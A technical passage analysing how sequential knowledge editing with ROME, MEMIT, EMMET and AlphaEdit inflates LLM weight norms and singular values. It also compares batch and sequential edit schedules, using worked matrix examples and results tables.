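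Rescaling every new value to a fixed length, in an attempt to break the feedback loop, kept the norm much closer to its original value. This supports the view that long new values cause the growth. It is little evidence about whether growth without rescaling is exponential, because the lemma predicts that fixed-length values would stop the growth either way, once old values had become equally long.

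*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) gives a different growth law. Under its main theorem, the norm can grow linearly in the worst case if the editor ignores earlier edits when computing the next update. Standard MEMIT seems to fit this description, since its covariance comes from ordinary text and never includes the keys of earlier edits. The worst-case limit is lower for editors that take past edits into account. In tests of 10,000 edits, made one fact at a time, the norms for the different kinds of editor followed the order the theorem predicts.

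A norm that grows exponentially will eventually exceed any linear bound, so the two laws can't both hold under the same assumptions. The linear bound presumably requires a fixed limit on the size of the target values or of the updates. If each update has norm at most c, then by the triangle inequality n updates can add at most nc. The feedback account has no such limit, because in it the updates keep getting larger. The experiment found that one kind of editor inflates the norm more than another, but this doesn't establish whether either norm grows linearly or exponentially.

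Norms can grow without feedback through the value search. Gupta and colleagues found rising norms under MEND and under fine-tuning of a few layers, neither of which computes a target value in this way. The feedback would explain why MEMIT's updates themselves grow during a run.

### What changes with a real covariance matrix

Normal MEMIT runs use a covariance matrix estimated from Wikipedia text, while Liu and colleagues' analysis and the matching experiments use the identity. Their appendix extends the lemma to a general C by a change of variables. Let C^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is C, and replace W with WC^½ and k with C^−½k. The product of the two is still Wk, and ROME's update takes the same form as before in the new variables. The lemma becomes

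‖(W + Δ)C^½‖² = ‖WC^½‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is correct, but it applies to ‖WC^½‖² rather than to the Frobenius norm of the weights, which the previous section reported. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, then ‖WC^½‖² is the average squared length of the matrix's output on that text. The two quantities can behave quite differently.

An edit can increase the norm of the weights even as it reduces the average squared output on ordinary text. For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and suppose that in ordinary text the first entry of the keys has a mean square of 1 and the second has a mean square of 0.01, with no correlation between them. The edit halves the value stored for the key (1, 0.1), from (1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.05). ROME's formula gives an edited matrix with rows (0.75, −2.5) and (−0.025, 0.75), which maps the key exactly to the new value. The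 average squared output on ordinary text falls from 1.01 to 0.63, as the general lemma predicts, but the squared norm of the weights rises from 2 to about 7.4.

The editor put most of the change into the second input direction, where ordinary keys are weak. Large weights there have little effect on how the model processes ordinary text, which is the purpose of the covariance, but they count fully toward the Frobenius norm. So with a real covariance matrix, even an edit with a shorter new value can increase the norm of the weights. This may be part of why Gupta and colleagues never saw the norm fall.

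For the same key and the same two values, C = I gives the smallest Frobenius norm of any update that maps k exactly to v_new. This doesn't guarantee that the simplified analysis gives a lower bound on growth over long runs, because a different covariance also changes what the model computes after each edit, and so changes the values the next search finds. If C is invertible and the output measure ‖WC^½‖² grew exponentially for long enough, the plain norm would have to grow at the same long-run rate, but the two could diverge considerably over a few thousand edits.

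MEMIT also differs from ROME in that it only partly meets its target. For a single fact, MEMIT's update is the ROME update multiplied by a fraction below one. This is equivalent to an exact edit towards a value partway from v_old to v_new, so the lemma holds with that value in place of v_new.

The lemma applies separately to each of Llama-3-8B's five edited matrices, each with its own key and values, but the step to exponential growth assumes that a matrix's values depend only on that matrix's norm. In MEMIT they also depend on the other four matrices. MEMIT finds one desired hidden state at layer 8, which already contains the outputs of layers 4 to 7, and derives every layer's target from it. Growth in layer 4 can therefore lengthen the corrections assigned to layer 8. If the relationships between the matrices stayed linear, growth would probably still be exponential, with one shared rate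 in the long run. But the layers could grow at different rates for a long time before that, so a trend fitted to one matrix may not describe the others.

### How the value search adds to the growth

The size of each step also depends on how far the value search goes. The search uses gradient descent to minimise −log p, where p is the probability of the new object. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so the search continues to strengthen the correction long after the new object has become the model's top answer. Increasing p from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the odds from 1:1 to 99:1 without changing that answer.

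Gupta and colleagues measured the result on 1,000 CounterFact facts, edited one at a time. They compared the probabilities of the edited facts with the probabilities the unedited models gave to facts learned in pre-training. EMMET is their batch version of ROME's equality-constrained update.

| Model | Facts from pre-training | After MEMIT | After AlphaEdit | After EMMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
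| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Every editing method gave the new facts a higher probability than the unedited models gave their own answers. Gupta and colleagues call this overfitting. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because an unedited model spreads its probability over several acceptable continuations, while the search concentrates it on one wording. For example, an unedited model might continue "plays the sport of" with "professional basketball" as well as "basketball". Still, an average probability of 0.98 or 0.99 over a thousand facts is far higher than these models normally give their answers.

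MEMIT's figures are probably lower because it delivers only part of the correction to the model, while EMMET delivers all of it. They don't show that MEMIT's search is more restrained. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the new object was the most probable output on every prompt, or a step or two later, EMMET's probability on GPT2-XL fell to 0.47 but MEMIT's fell to 0.14, below the level of ordinary facts. MEMIT's larger drop is expected if it loses some of the correction when writing it into the weights, and it suggests that ordinary MEMIT depends on an overshooting search to make up for the loss.

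By the lemma, if the correction is roughly perpendicular to the old value, the squared norm rises in proportion to ‖δ‖², so a correction twice as long adds four times as much. This is consistent with the result in the previous section, where stopping the search early reduced the growth on Llama-3-8B from more than tenfold to about threefold. Over-optimisation causes at least part of the norm growth, because over-optimised values are longer and therefore enlarge the matrix more, although the published version of Gupta and colleagues' paper lists over-optimised activations and norm growth as separate causes of degradation. Over-optimisation can't explain all of the growth, because the norm still tripled without most of it.

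### What the different growth laws predict

Suppose that a matrix's norm grows tenfold over 5,000 single-fact edits. If the growth is exponential, the norm grows by a factor of about 1.00046 per edit (the 5,000th root of 10) and doubles about every 1,500 edits. The squared norm grows by a factor of about 1.00092 per edit, so K(s_new − s_old) is only 0.00092. New values therefore need to outgrow old ones only very slightly to produce tenfold growth.

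Suppose instead that the updates are all the same size and uncorrelated with each other and with the original weights. The squared norm has to grow to 100 times its original value over 5,000 edits, so each edit adds 0.0198 times that value, and each update's norm is about 14% of the original matrix's. The table compares these two cases with linear growth, with all three set to reach the same norm at 5,000 edits.

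| Edits | Norm ratio, exponential | Norm ratio, linear | Norm ratio, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 2,500 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 19 | 14 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 37 | 20 |

Exponential growth is the slowest of the three at first but by far the fastest later. Under the square-root law, the first doubling takes about 150 edits, and each further doubling takes four times as many as the one before.

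The GPT-J matrix of the previous section doesn't follow any of these curves exactly. If its growth over the first 2,000 facts had continued linearly, the ratio would have reached 261 at 10,000 facts, while square-root growth would have given 118. The measured ratio was 199, far below what exponential growth at the initial rate would produce. The batch size and covariance probably differed from those in Liu and colleagues' runs, so this doesn't refute their finding. But feedback of constant strength poorly describes at least one long MEMIT run, even if later updates were larger than earlier ones.

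Because of this uncertainty, nobody can infer the number of edits from a norm ratio. The three curves in the table are all calibrated to tenfold growth at 5,000 edits, yet a norm ratio of 3.2 would correspond to about 2,500 edits under exponential growth, 1,200 under linear growth and fewer than 500 under the square-root law.

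## What happens to the singular values and singular vectors

Two edited matrices can have the same norm ratio even if one grew along a single direction and the other along thousands, or if the singular vectors rotated in only one of them. Research on edited models describes these changes with four quantities. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the most the matrix can stretch an input. The condition number is σ₁ divided by the smallest singular value. The top share is the fraction of the total that comes from the few largest singular values. Rotation is the angle between a singular vector before and after editing.

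These quantities often change together, but none determines another. This is easiest to see with diagonal matrices, because their singular values are the absolute values of the diagonal entries and their singular vectors lie along the axes. Each row of the table below the first changes exactly one quantity.

| Diagonal entries | Largest singular value | Condition number | Top component's share | Turn of the top input direction |
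|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 (original) | 4 | 4 | 57% | – |
| 12, 6, 3 | 12 | 4 | 57% | 0° |
| 4, 2.9, 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 57% | 0° |
| 4, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 67% | 0° |
| 2, 4, 1 | 4 | 4 | 57% | 90° |

The norm, a fifth quantity, can also change separately. A diagonal matrix with entries 4, 4, 4 has a norm 51% larger than the original's, but the same largest singular value and a lower condition number.

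The top component's share also depends on whether one sums the singular values or their squares. In the original matrix, it accounts for 57% of the sum of the singular values but 76% of the sum of their squares, which is the squared Frobenius norm. Zhang and colleagues use the plain sum and call it energy, a word that often refers to the sum of squares.

### The largest singular value and the condition number

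Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, presented what they describe as the first theoretical account of why sequential edits damage a model's general abilities. They edited Llama-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, one CounterFact fact at a time, and tracked the spectrum of one edited matrix per method. The largest singular value and the condition number rose under all three editors, while the smallest singular value hardly changed. Ma and colleagues also added up all the updates made so far and computed the largest singular value of the sum:

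| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |

Under MEND, the largest singular value at first grows almost in proportion to the number of edits, which suggests that successive updates share a direction. Under MEMIT, it rises only threefold between 10 and 100 edits, then fortyfold over the next 100. By the triangle inequality, the largest singular values of those last 100 updates must average at least 9.1, which is more than the largest singular value of the first ten updates combined.

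Ma and colleagues attribute the growth to overlap between edits. In their extreme example, N edits all write the same new answer to the same question, so the summed update is N times as strong as a single edit. In a real sequence, the second edit would start from a model that already gives the new answer, so it would have little left to change. Overlap between edits to different facts is more plausible, but they didn't measure it.

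The smallest singular value can rise only slightly, because each single-fact edit with ROME or MEMIT changes the matrix by only rank one. After 200 of these edits, the smallest singular value cannot exceed the 201st smallest value of the original matrix. It could have fallen but didn't in these experiments, so the condition number rose only because σ₁ did.

### A bound in which the largest singular value cancels

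Ma and colleagues use perturbation theory to argue that a higher condition number makes a model more vulnerable to the next edit. Suppose the matrix already stores a pair, Wk = v, and an edit adds E to W. They ask how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the old value, so that (W + E)(k + Δk) = v. A large Δk means that the edit has disturbed the pair badly. For a full-rank matrix with more columns than rows, which is their case, one term of their theorem vanishes and leaves

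‖Δk‖/‖k‖ ≤ κ̂ ‖E₁‖₂/‖W‖₂ + Ψ(κ̂E₂/‖W‖₂)

Here ‖·‖₂ is the largest singular value of a matrix. E₁ is the part of the edit that acts on inputs W responds to, and E₂ is the part that acts on inputs W maps to zero. The function Ψ(F) = ‖F‖₂/√(1 + ‖F‖₂²) increases with the size of F but stays below 1. κ̂ is at most κ/γ, where κ is the condition number of W and γ = 1 − κ‖E₁‖₂/‖W‖₂ must be positive. Both terms contain κ̂, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the potential disturbance from a new edit grows with the condition number.

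Their measurements don't support this conclusion. Since κ = σ₁/σ_min and ‖W‖₂ = σ₁, κ/‖W‖₂ is 1/σ_min. The largest singular value cancels throughout the bound, including in γ. For an edit of a given size, the bound therefore depends on the smallest singular value, which hardly changed in their experiments. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (4, 1) and (40, 1) have condition numbers of 4 and 40, but adding 0.5 to the second entry of either one moves the key for the value (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (0, 0.67).

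The bound does loosen if the edits grow along with the matrix, so that ‖E‖₂/‖W‖₂ stays constant while κ rises. The feedback described in the previous section could have that effect. But then larger edits would cause the extra disturbance, and the condition number would only be rising alongside them. The bound also concerns an adjustment to the key that the model never makes. The model applies the edited matrix to the old key k, so its output is off by Ek, whose length is at most ‖E‖₂‖k‖ regardless of W's condition number.

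The condition number isn't a reliable measure of damage either. Xu and colleagues found that it rose substantially on Llama-3-8B under ROME and MEMIT, and less under RECT and AlphaEdit. They also left-multiplied the weight matrix by random orthogonal matrices. Like MOSE's updates, these rotate the output directions without changing the singular values, so the condition number stays constant. But randomly rotating a layer's outputs would almost certainly ruin its contribution to the model.

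PRUNE, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, acts on the summed update. It compresses any singular value σ̂ of the update that exceeds the original matrix's σ₁ to

σ₁ + log_α(σ̂/σ₁)

where α is a setting. If σ₁ were 10 and α were e, the value 935 would become about 14.5. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, 100 plain MEMIT edits reduced Llama-2-7B's scores on downstream tasks to nearly zero. With PRUNE the scores stayed close to the unedited model's, and the edits held up better too. This is good evidence that the strongest components of the summed update were larger than the edits needed. It doesn't single out the condition number, because PRUNE shrinks the update itself and reduces σ₁ at the same time.

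### Which directions the model depends on

Zhang and colleagues studied the singular vectors as well as the singular values. To find which part of the spectrum supports a model's general abilities, they first rebuilt MLP matrices in Llama-3-8B from only their largest singular components and tested the model on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The components holding the top 5% of the energy recovered about 62.6% of the original performance. Each matrix has 4,096 singular values, so 5% of the energy takes at most 205 components, and fewer if the top ones are much larger than average. Part of the 62.6% may not reflect ability, since random guessing gets about half the answers right on a two-way task.

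They then divided the spectrum into ten groups, each with a tenth of the energy, and disturbed one group at a time. The disturbance was a random matrix that mapped the group's input directions to all the output directions, scaled to the same Frobenius norm for every group. Disturbing the top 20% of the energy sharply reduced performance, while disturbing the bottom 30% had little or no effect.

The most important directions may be the most fragile because they carry more of the signal, though Zhang and colleagues call this result paradoxical. For an input x, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to the average of (v·x)² over the group's input directions v. If ordinary inputs are strongest along the dominant directions, a disturbance there changes the output more than one of the same norm elsewhere.

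In a second experiment, which gives better evidence of real sensitivity, the random matrix mapped all the input directions to one group of output directions. This made the expected size of the change in the output the same for every group, but disturbing the dominant output directions still did substantially more harm. The rest of the model therefore seems more sensitive to errors in those directions.

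### How the dominant directions change during editing

Zhang and colleagues followed these directions through a sequence of 2,000 CounterFact edits, which they made to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. They measured similarity to the original matrix in two ways.

Low-rank subspace similarity compares the dominant parts of the two matrices as wholes. Let Ŵ₀ be the original matrix rebuilt from the components that hold its top 10% of energy, and Ŵ_t the same for the matrix after round t. The measure is

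LS_t = ⟨Ŵ_t, Ŵ₀⟩ / (‖Ŵ_t‖ ‖Ŵ₀‖)

which is the cosine between the two matrices as vectors. It equals 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal.

Singular vector similarity tracks individual directions by computing the cosine between a dominant singular vector of the edited matrix and each singular vector of the original. If the edited vector still points along one of the old directions, one cosine is 1 (or −1, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary) and the others are 0. If it is now a mixture of many old directions, all the cosines are small.

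Editing success and GLUE scores were stable in the early rounds, dropped quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The dominant singular vectors turned gradually and were nearly orthogonal to their original directions by round 20. Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in the output directions. Subspace similarity stayed near its starting value until about round 15, then fell sharply. They describe this drop as closely mirroring the loss of performance, but the model had already been getting worse for several rounds, so the drop would have been a late warning.

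The pattern also appears with AlphaEdit. In a run of 10,000 edits, the highest cosine with any original vector fell steadily and ended below 0.3, an angle of more than 72 degrees. When REVIVE filtered MEMIT's updates, the highest cosine stayed at 1.

These results are weaker evidence that edits destroy the old components, because subspace similarity can fall even when those components remain. Suppose an edit changes the diagonal matrix (4, 2, 1) to (4, 5, 1), and we keep only the top component of each. The similarity falls from 1 to 0 because the strongest component has moved from the first axis to the second. The original top component, with strength 4 on the first axis, is unchanged but now ranks second.

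The falling cosines on Llama-3-8B show that the new top singular vectors were not just the old ones in a new order. Reordering alone would leave the highest cosine at 1, as in the example, where the second axis was already a singular vector of the original matrix. A new component can still outrank the old ones without erasing them. Llama-3-8B's edited matrices take inputs with 14,336 entries, but at most 4,096 independent input directions originally affect the output. An edit can add a strong component along one of the other 10,240 without changing how the matrix maps inputs in the original 4,096.

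Rotation of the old components would change the model's outputs for ordinary inputs. Replacement, in which a new component joins the old ones, would change an output only to the extent that the input has a part along the new input direction. MEMIT's covariance term favours directions that are rare in ordinary text, so replacement could explain some of the measured change. One could distinguish the two by projecting the edited matrix onto the original singular vectors and checking whether the old components keep their strength, which neither similarity measure does.

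### When an update must appear at the top

Whether an edit shows up among the largest singular values depends on its strength and its direction. Weyl's inequality, a standard theorem about singular values, gives a limit that holds for every direction:

|σᵢ(W + Δ) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(Δ) for every i

Here W is the original matrix and Δ is the sum of all updates so far. The inequality means that no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of the accumulated update. Exchanging the roles of W and Δ gives a lower limit on the edited matrix:

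σ₁(W + Δ) ≥ σ₁(Δ) − σ₁(W)

If σ₁(Δ) is more than twice σ₁(W), the edited matrix must have a singular value larger than any in the original. Likewise, if five singular values of the update exceed 2σ₁(W), at least five singular values of the edited matrix exceed σ₁(W).

The factor of two cannot be lower. For example, subtracting 8 from the first entry of the diagonal matrix (4, 2, 1) gives (−4, 2, 1), which has the same singular values. The update's singular value of 8 is twice the matrix's largest, but the update only reverses the sign of the top component.

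Below this threshold, the outcome depends on how the update aligns with the matrix. Adding 1.5 to the last entry gives (4, 2, 2.5). The edited component now ranks second, and the list of singular values (4, 2.5 and 2) shows no sign of an edit. In a real matrix, such a component would be one of thousands of middling singular values, which researchers call the bulk. Adding 4 instead gives (4, 2, 5), which makes the edited component the largest. An update can therefore stay hidden if it avoids the dominant directions and leaves the components it affects weaker than the existing top ones.

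For a single fact, the relevant strength is the norm of the ROME update, since a rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value. In the simplified case that Liu and colleagues analyse, this norm is ‖v_new − v_old‖/‖k‖. For the same key and values, using a real covariance cannot make this norm smaller. The edit may still not stand out, because one fact may need only a modest change to the output.

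On Llama-2-7B, the summed update from ten MEMIT edits had a largest singular value of 7.46. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of the matrix can have moved by more than that, but whether a new one appeared at the top depends on the directions of the singular vectors. After 200 edits, the update's largest singular value was 935. In the conference version, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) plot the largest singular value of the MEMIT-edited matrix from the unedited state up to 180 edits, on an axis that runs to about 300, so the original σ₁ was around 300 or less. If the plot and these update figures describe the same layer, Weyl's inequality implies that the edits produced a new top singular value of at least about 635 by edit 200, more than double anything in the plot.

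For the GPT-J matrix whose norm grew 199-fold, the norms alone are enough to show that at least one singular value after editing is well above all the original ones. After 10,000 edits, the squares of the matrix's 4,096 singular values add up to 20,946.66², so the largest singular value must be at least 20,946.66/64, or about 327. No singular value of the original matrix can have been larger than that matrix's entire norm, 105.51.

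The same argument doesn't work for the roughly tenfold norm growth that Gupta and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B. In a matrix with 4,096 singular values, the norm must grow more than 64-fold to guarantee that the largest singular value has increased. Tenfold growth could leave the largest singular value no higher than before only if it were spread very evenly across the singular values. That seems unlikely, but the norm alone doesn't rule it out.

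### How concentrated the growth is

A new top singular value doesn't show that a few directions account for most of the growth, because many others may have grown too. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report what share of the added norm the top components account for. In the Llama-2-7B experiment, the summed update had rank 200 or less after 200 MEMIT edits, so its top component, with a singular value of 935, could have accounted for anywhere from 0.5% to nearly all of the update's squared norm.

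The number of edits limits how many directions the growth can spread across. If an update has rank r, all but the r largest singular values of the edited matrix together hold no more squared norm than the original matrix did. GPT-J's layer 3 matrix had received 2,000 facts when its norm reached 5,590.36, so the accumulated update had rank 2,000 at most. The smallest 2,096 singular values therefore held at most the original matrix's squared norm, 105.51², which is 0.04% of the new total, and more than 99.9% lay in fewer than half of the directions. After the first 100 facts, all but a similarly small part must have lain in at most 100 directions. By 10,000 facts, the rank no longer sets a limit because the update can reach all 4,096 directions.

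The L1 norm of this matrix rose from 688,000 to 3.92 million over the 10,000 edits. If a single component with a singular value near 20,900 had taken all the growth, and the entries of its two singular vectors were roughly normally distributed, the absolute values of the component's entries would add up to about 109 million, far above the measured total. A single component could therefore account for the growth only if its vectors were concentrated in relatively few entries.

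Both norms are also consistent with a change spread evenly across many singular directions. For example, adding 327 to one weight in each of the 4,096 rows, with no two in the same column, would give 4,096 singular values of about 327. This would raise the Frobenius norm to about the measured value and add only 1.3 million to the L1 norm. The example shows that a few very large weights don't necessarily imply a few dominant directions, though it isn't a realistic picture of MEMIT's updates.

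Other work suggests that the information in an edit is concentrated, though not necessarily where the norm grows. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) cites Youssef and colleagues' finding that edited information lies largely in the dominant singular subspace of the edited matrix. It also cites Li and Chu (2025), who preserved strong editing performance while keeping only the top singular vectors of an update and the largest entries within them. However, a fact may depend on a fairly small component, and a very large component may contribute little to any particular fact. PRUNE's results suggest that much of the largest components' magnitude is unnecessary.

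One could easily measure the concentration directly by computing the singular values of an edited matrix at several points in a run, squaring them, and recording the share of the total held by the top 1, 10 and 100. Zhang and colleagues already compute an SVD of the current matrix before every update that REVIVE filters, so this would add almost no computation.

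## One large batch or many small steps

Most of the growth described so far appeared in models edited in many steps. Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT for a single large step, and writing 10,000 facts at once does not necessarily change the weights in the same way as writing them one after another. Both schedules use the same formula but solve different least-squares problems.

### What each schedule protects

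With one batch of N facts, MEMIT looks for the matrix W that minimises

‖(W − W₀)K₀‖² + ‖Wk₁ − v₁‖² + … + ‖Wk_N − v_N‖²

The first term penalises changes to the outputs for the old keys K₀, and the others penalise errors on the new facts. If the editor writes one fact per update, step t minimises only

‖(W − W_{t−1})K₀‖² + ‖Wk_t − v_t‖²

When MEMIT makes edits in sequence, the calculation of each new update leaves out the facts edited earlier. C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ stays the same throughout, so the key of an earlier edit gets no more protection than it had before that edit.

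In a sequence, each update is also compared with the previous matrix rather than the original W₀, so later steps don't penalize the drift from earlier ones. Suppose the edits change the outputs on old keys by 100 units in total, always in the same direction. In a single update, the penalty is 100², or 10,000. In 100 updates of one unit each, the penalties add up to only 100. With the same λ, a sequence can therefore drift much further from the original than a batch.

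A sequence of batches falls between one large batch and a series of single edits. In 100 updates of 100 facts, MEMIT balances each fact against the other 99 in its batch, but not against those in earlier batches.

### When the two schedules coincide

A small change to the sequential update makes it end at exactly the batch solution. Suppose that the editor fixes all the target values in advance, and let

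A_t = C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_tk_tᵀ

By the normal equation, the best matrix W_t for the first t facts together satisfies

W_tA_t = W₀C₀ + v₁k₁ᵀ + … + v_tk_tᵀ

Subtracting the same equation for the first t − 1 facts leaves W_tA_t = W_{t−1}A_{t−1} + v_tk_tᵀ. Now replace A_{t−1} with A_t − k_tk_tᵀ and multiply by the inverse of A_t:

W_t = W_{t−1} + (v_t − W_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀA_t⁻¹

This is MEMIT's update for a single fact, except that the covariance now includes the keys of all earlier edits. The order of the facts doesn't affect the final matrix, because the sums in A_t and in the normal equation don't depend on order.

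The method is called recursive least squares, and *Regularization-Induced Bias and Consistency in Recursive Least Squares* (2021) gives the general theorem. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* applies it to MEMIT and to AlphaEdit. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an editor called RLSEdit, which also penalises the distance from W₀ directly. RLSEdit stores the inverse of its version of A_t and updates it after each edit, so the computation per edit doesn't grow with the number of earlier edits.

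Ordinary sequential MEMIT breaks both conditions. Adding the earlier keys is easy, and AlphaEdit already does it. Keeping the targets fixed is harder, because MEMIT searches for each value on the model left by the previous edits. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the new value is the current output W_{t−1}k_t plus a correction, so whatever earlier edits added to that output becomes part of the new target. The feedback described earlier can also make the corrections longer as the matrix grows. In a single batch, MEMIT finds all the targets before it changes any weights, so neither effect can occur.

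An editor can keep the targets fixed by retaining a copy of the original model and running every target search on that copy, as *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* does. The two schedules are then equivalent for one edited layer, apart from rounding errors. With several edited layers, they are exactly equivalent only if each layer has its own fixed keys and targets. In standard MEMIT, updating layer 4 changes the keys that reach layer 5, and this change happens at different times under the two schedules.

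Matching the batch solution isn't always desirable. If someone edits the same fact twice, for instance because an office has changed hands again, the batch solution gives both answers equal weight. A plain sequence of edits favours the later one, which is presumably what the user wants.

### Two overlapping keys

The small matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), shows how much each condition matters. It has norm 7.07 and maps the key (1, 0) to (3, 4) and the key (1, 1) to (3, 9). The keys are 45 degrees apart, so an edit to one also changes the output for the other. In this example, C₀ is the identity matrix.

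The first edit is meant to add (3, 4) to the output for the first key. The second should either add the same vector to the output for the second key or subtract it. With fixed targets, the editor measures both corrections from the original outputs, while with fresh targets it measures the second from the output after the first edit, as in a real run.

| Schedule | Final norm, same correction | Final norm, opposite corrections |
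|---|---|---|
| One batch | 9.90 | 6.78 |
| Sequence, earlier key added, fixed targets | 9.90 | 6.78 |
| Plain sequence, fixed targets | 10.09 | 6.02 |
| Sequence, earlier key added, fresh targets | 10.83 | 7.43 |
| Plain sequence, fresh targets | 11.19 | 6.96 |

When the corrections agree, leaving out the earlier key raises the norm by only 2% over the batch. Fresh targets have a larger effect. A plain sequence with fresh targets ends 13% above the batch, because the second edit adds its full correction even though the first has already moved the output partway.

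When the corrections are opposite, the plain sequence with fixed targets has the smallest norm, but only because the second edit has erased the first. The matrix again maps (1, 0) to its original output, (3, 4). The batch solution keeps 20% of the first correction and 40% of the second. A sequence can therefore produce a smaller norm than a batch, and a smaller norm can mean that edits have been lost.

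The extreme case is two facts with the same key. Keys depend on the subject's name, so facts about one subject have nearly identical keys even when they need different values. A batched edit can then only compromise between those values. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that MEMIT's success rate drops sharply at a batch size of two when the facts share a subject, but does not decline significantly up to a batch size of 100 when the subjects differ.

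### Which schedule works better

In MEMIT's first large test, Meng and colleagues found that a single MEMIT batch of 10,000 facts worked far better than 10,000 successive ROME edits. The two runs used different editing methods as well as different schedules, so the test doesn't settle whether one large batch is better than many small steps.

EMMET helps separate the effect of the edit schedule from that of the constraint, because it writes batches under ROME's equality constraint. Gupta and colleagues tested EMMET and MEMIT on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B with batches of 4 to 10,000 facts, and the two methods performed very similarly. ROME's failure over 10,000 steps therefore more likely comes from the schedule than from the constraint. In practice, though, EMMET doesn't meet the constraint quite exactly, because it has to invert a matrix that is nearly singular when keys overlap, and Gupta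 and colleagues add 0.1 to the diagonal to make this possible.

They wrote each batch into a fresh copy of the model, so a larger batch also meant more facts in the model. Their experiment therefore doesn't compare schedules directly. A fair comparison has to keep the total number of facts the same.

In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) wrote 4,096 CounterFact facts into layer 1 of Llama-3-8B, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. Four batches of 1,024 gave the best results. The single batch of 4,096 was the worst for edit success and reworded prompts, though larger batches did better at preserving neighbouring facts. Yoon and colleagues conclude that editors should make several batched edits in sequence instead of aiming for ever larger batches.

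Their choice of λ weakens this conclusion. They tuned it at a batch size of 1,024, apparently settled on 50,000, and used that value for every schedule. But λ penalises a single batch for its total drift from the original weights, and each of four sequential updates only for its own step, so the same λ restrains the single batch more. Lower edit success with better-preserved neighbours is what a larger λ produces. In their tuning runs, raising λ from 50,000 to 500,000 reduced edit success from 97.7% to 43.6% and raised the neighbourhood score from 73.2% to 87.1%. The single batch might have done better with a smaller λ.

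Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found the opposite trend on the same model. They wrote up to 1,000 facts into it from QAEdit, a set of real questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly. MEMIT did best with all the facts in one batch, and its scores fell sharply as the batches got smaller. When it wrote 1,000 facts one at a time, its success rate was 0.000. Even the best result for 1,000 facts was below 30%, under a strict test in which another language model judged the full answer. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, worked best one fact at a time, so the advantage of large batches does not hold for all editing methods.

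The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues tested batches of up to 1,000 facts, about the size that Yoon and colleagues found best. The studies do disagree about small batches. They used different datasets and scoring, and probably edited different layers, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new object is more probable than the old one, which can happen about half the time in a model that no longer works.

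Yang and colleagues also observed the forgetting predicted by the algebra. They wrote 100 facts in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each update. The first batch's success rate started high but then fell sharply, and later batches were less successful to begin with.

Evidence from longer runs favours large batches. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits to an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, while batch editing still worked with 10,000 facts. But large batches also have limits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) wrote single batches of 500 to 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B and found that performance without its own method generally worsened faster as the batch grew. *EAMET* (2025) used AlphaEdit to write a total of 2,000 facts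 into Llama-2-7B in batches of 100 to 500. Changing the way targets were chosen improved the results at every batch size, so the best size may depend on the targets as well as the schedule.

### What happens to the norms

These batch-size experiments compare the schedules by how well the edits work, which gives little information about norms. The most relevant norm measurements come from sequential editors that meet one or both of the conditions for matching a batch.

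Besides the linear worst-case limit for a plain sequence, described earlier, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives two lower ones. All three assume that keys and residuals never exceed a fixed length:

- If the editor adds earlier keys to the covariance, A_t grows roughly in proportion to t and its inverse shrinks like 1/t. The updates can then add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows as a logarithm.
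- With fixed targets as well, the total update is a sum of t residual–key products multiplied by the inverse of A_t. The sum and A_t both grow in proportion to t, so the product stays below a constant.

After 10,000 edits, the logarithmic limit on the added norm is about ten times the constant one. But real residuals don't have a fixed length. In a run of single-fact edits using MEMIT with earlier keys added, the norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, which logarithmic growth can't explain. The paper attributes such rises to keys and residuals that grow with the weights. Protecting the earlier keys therefore delays the growth but doesn't reliably prevent it. This fits the small example, where fresh targets added more to the norm than the missing key did.

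With both conditions met, the norms grew slowly. These are the values for Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model, after CounterFact edits made one at a time:

| Facts edited | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
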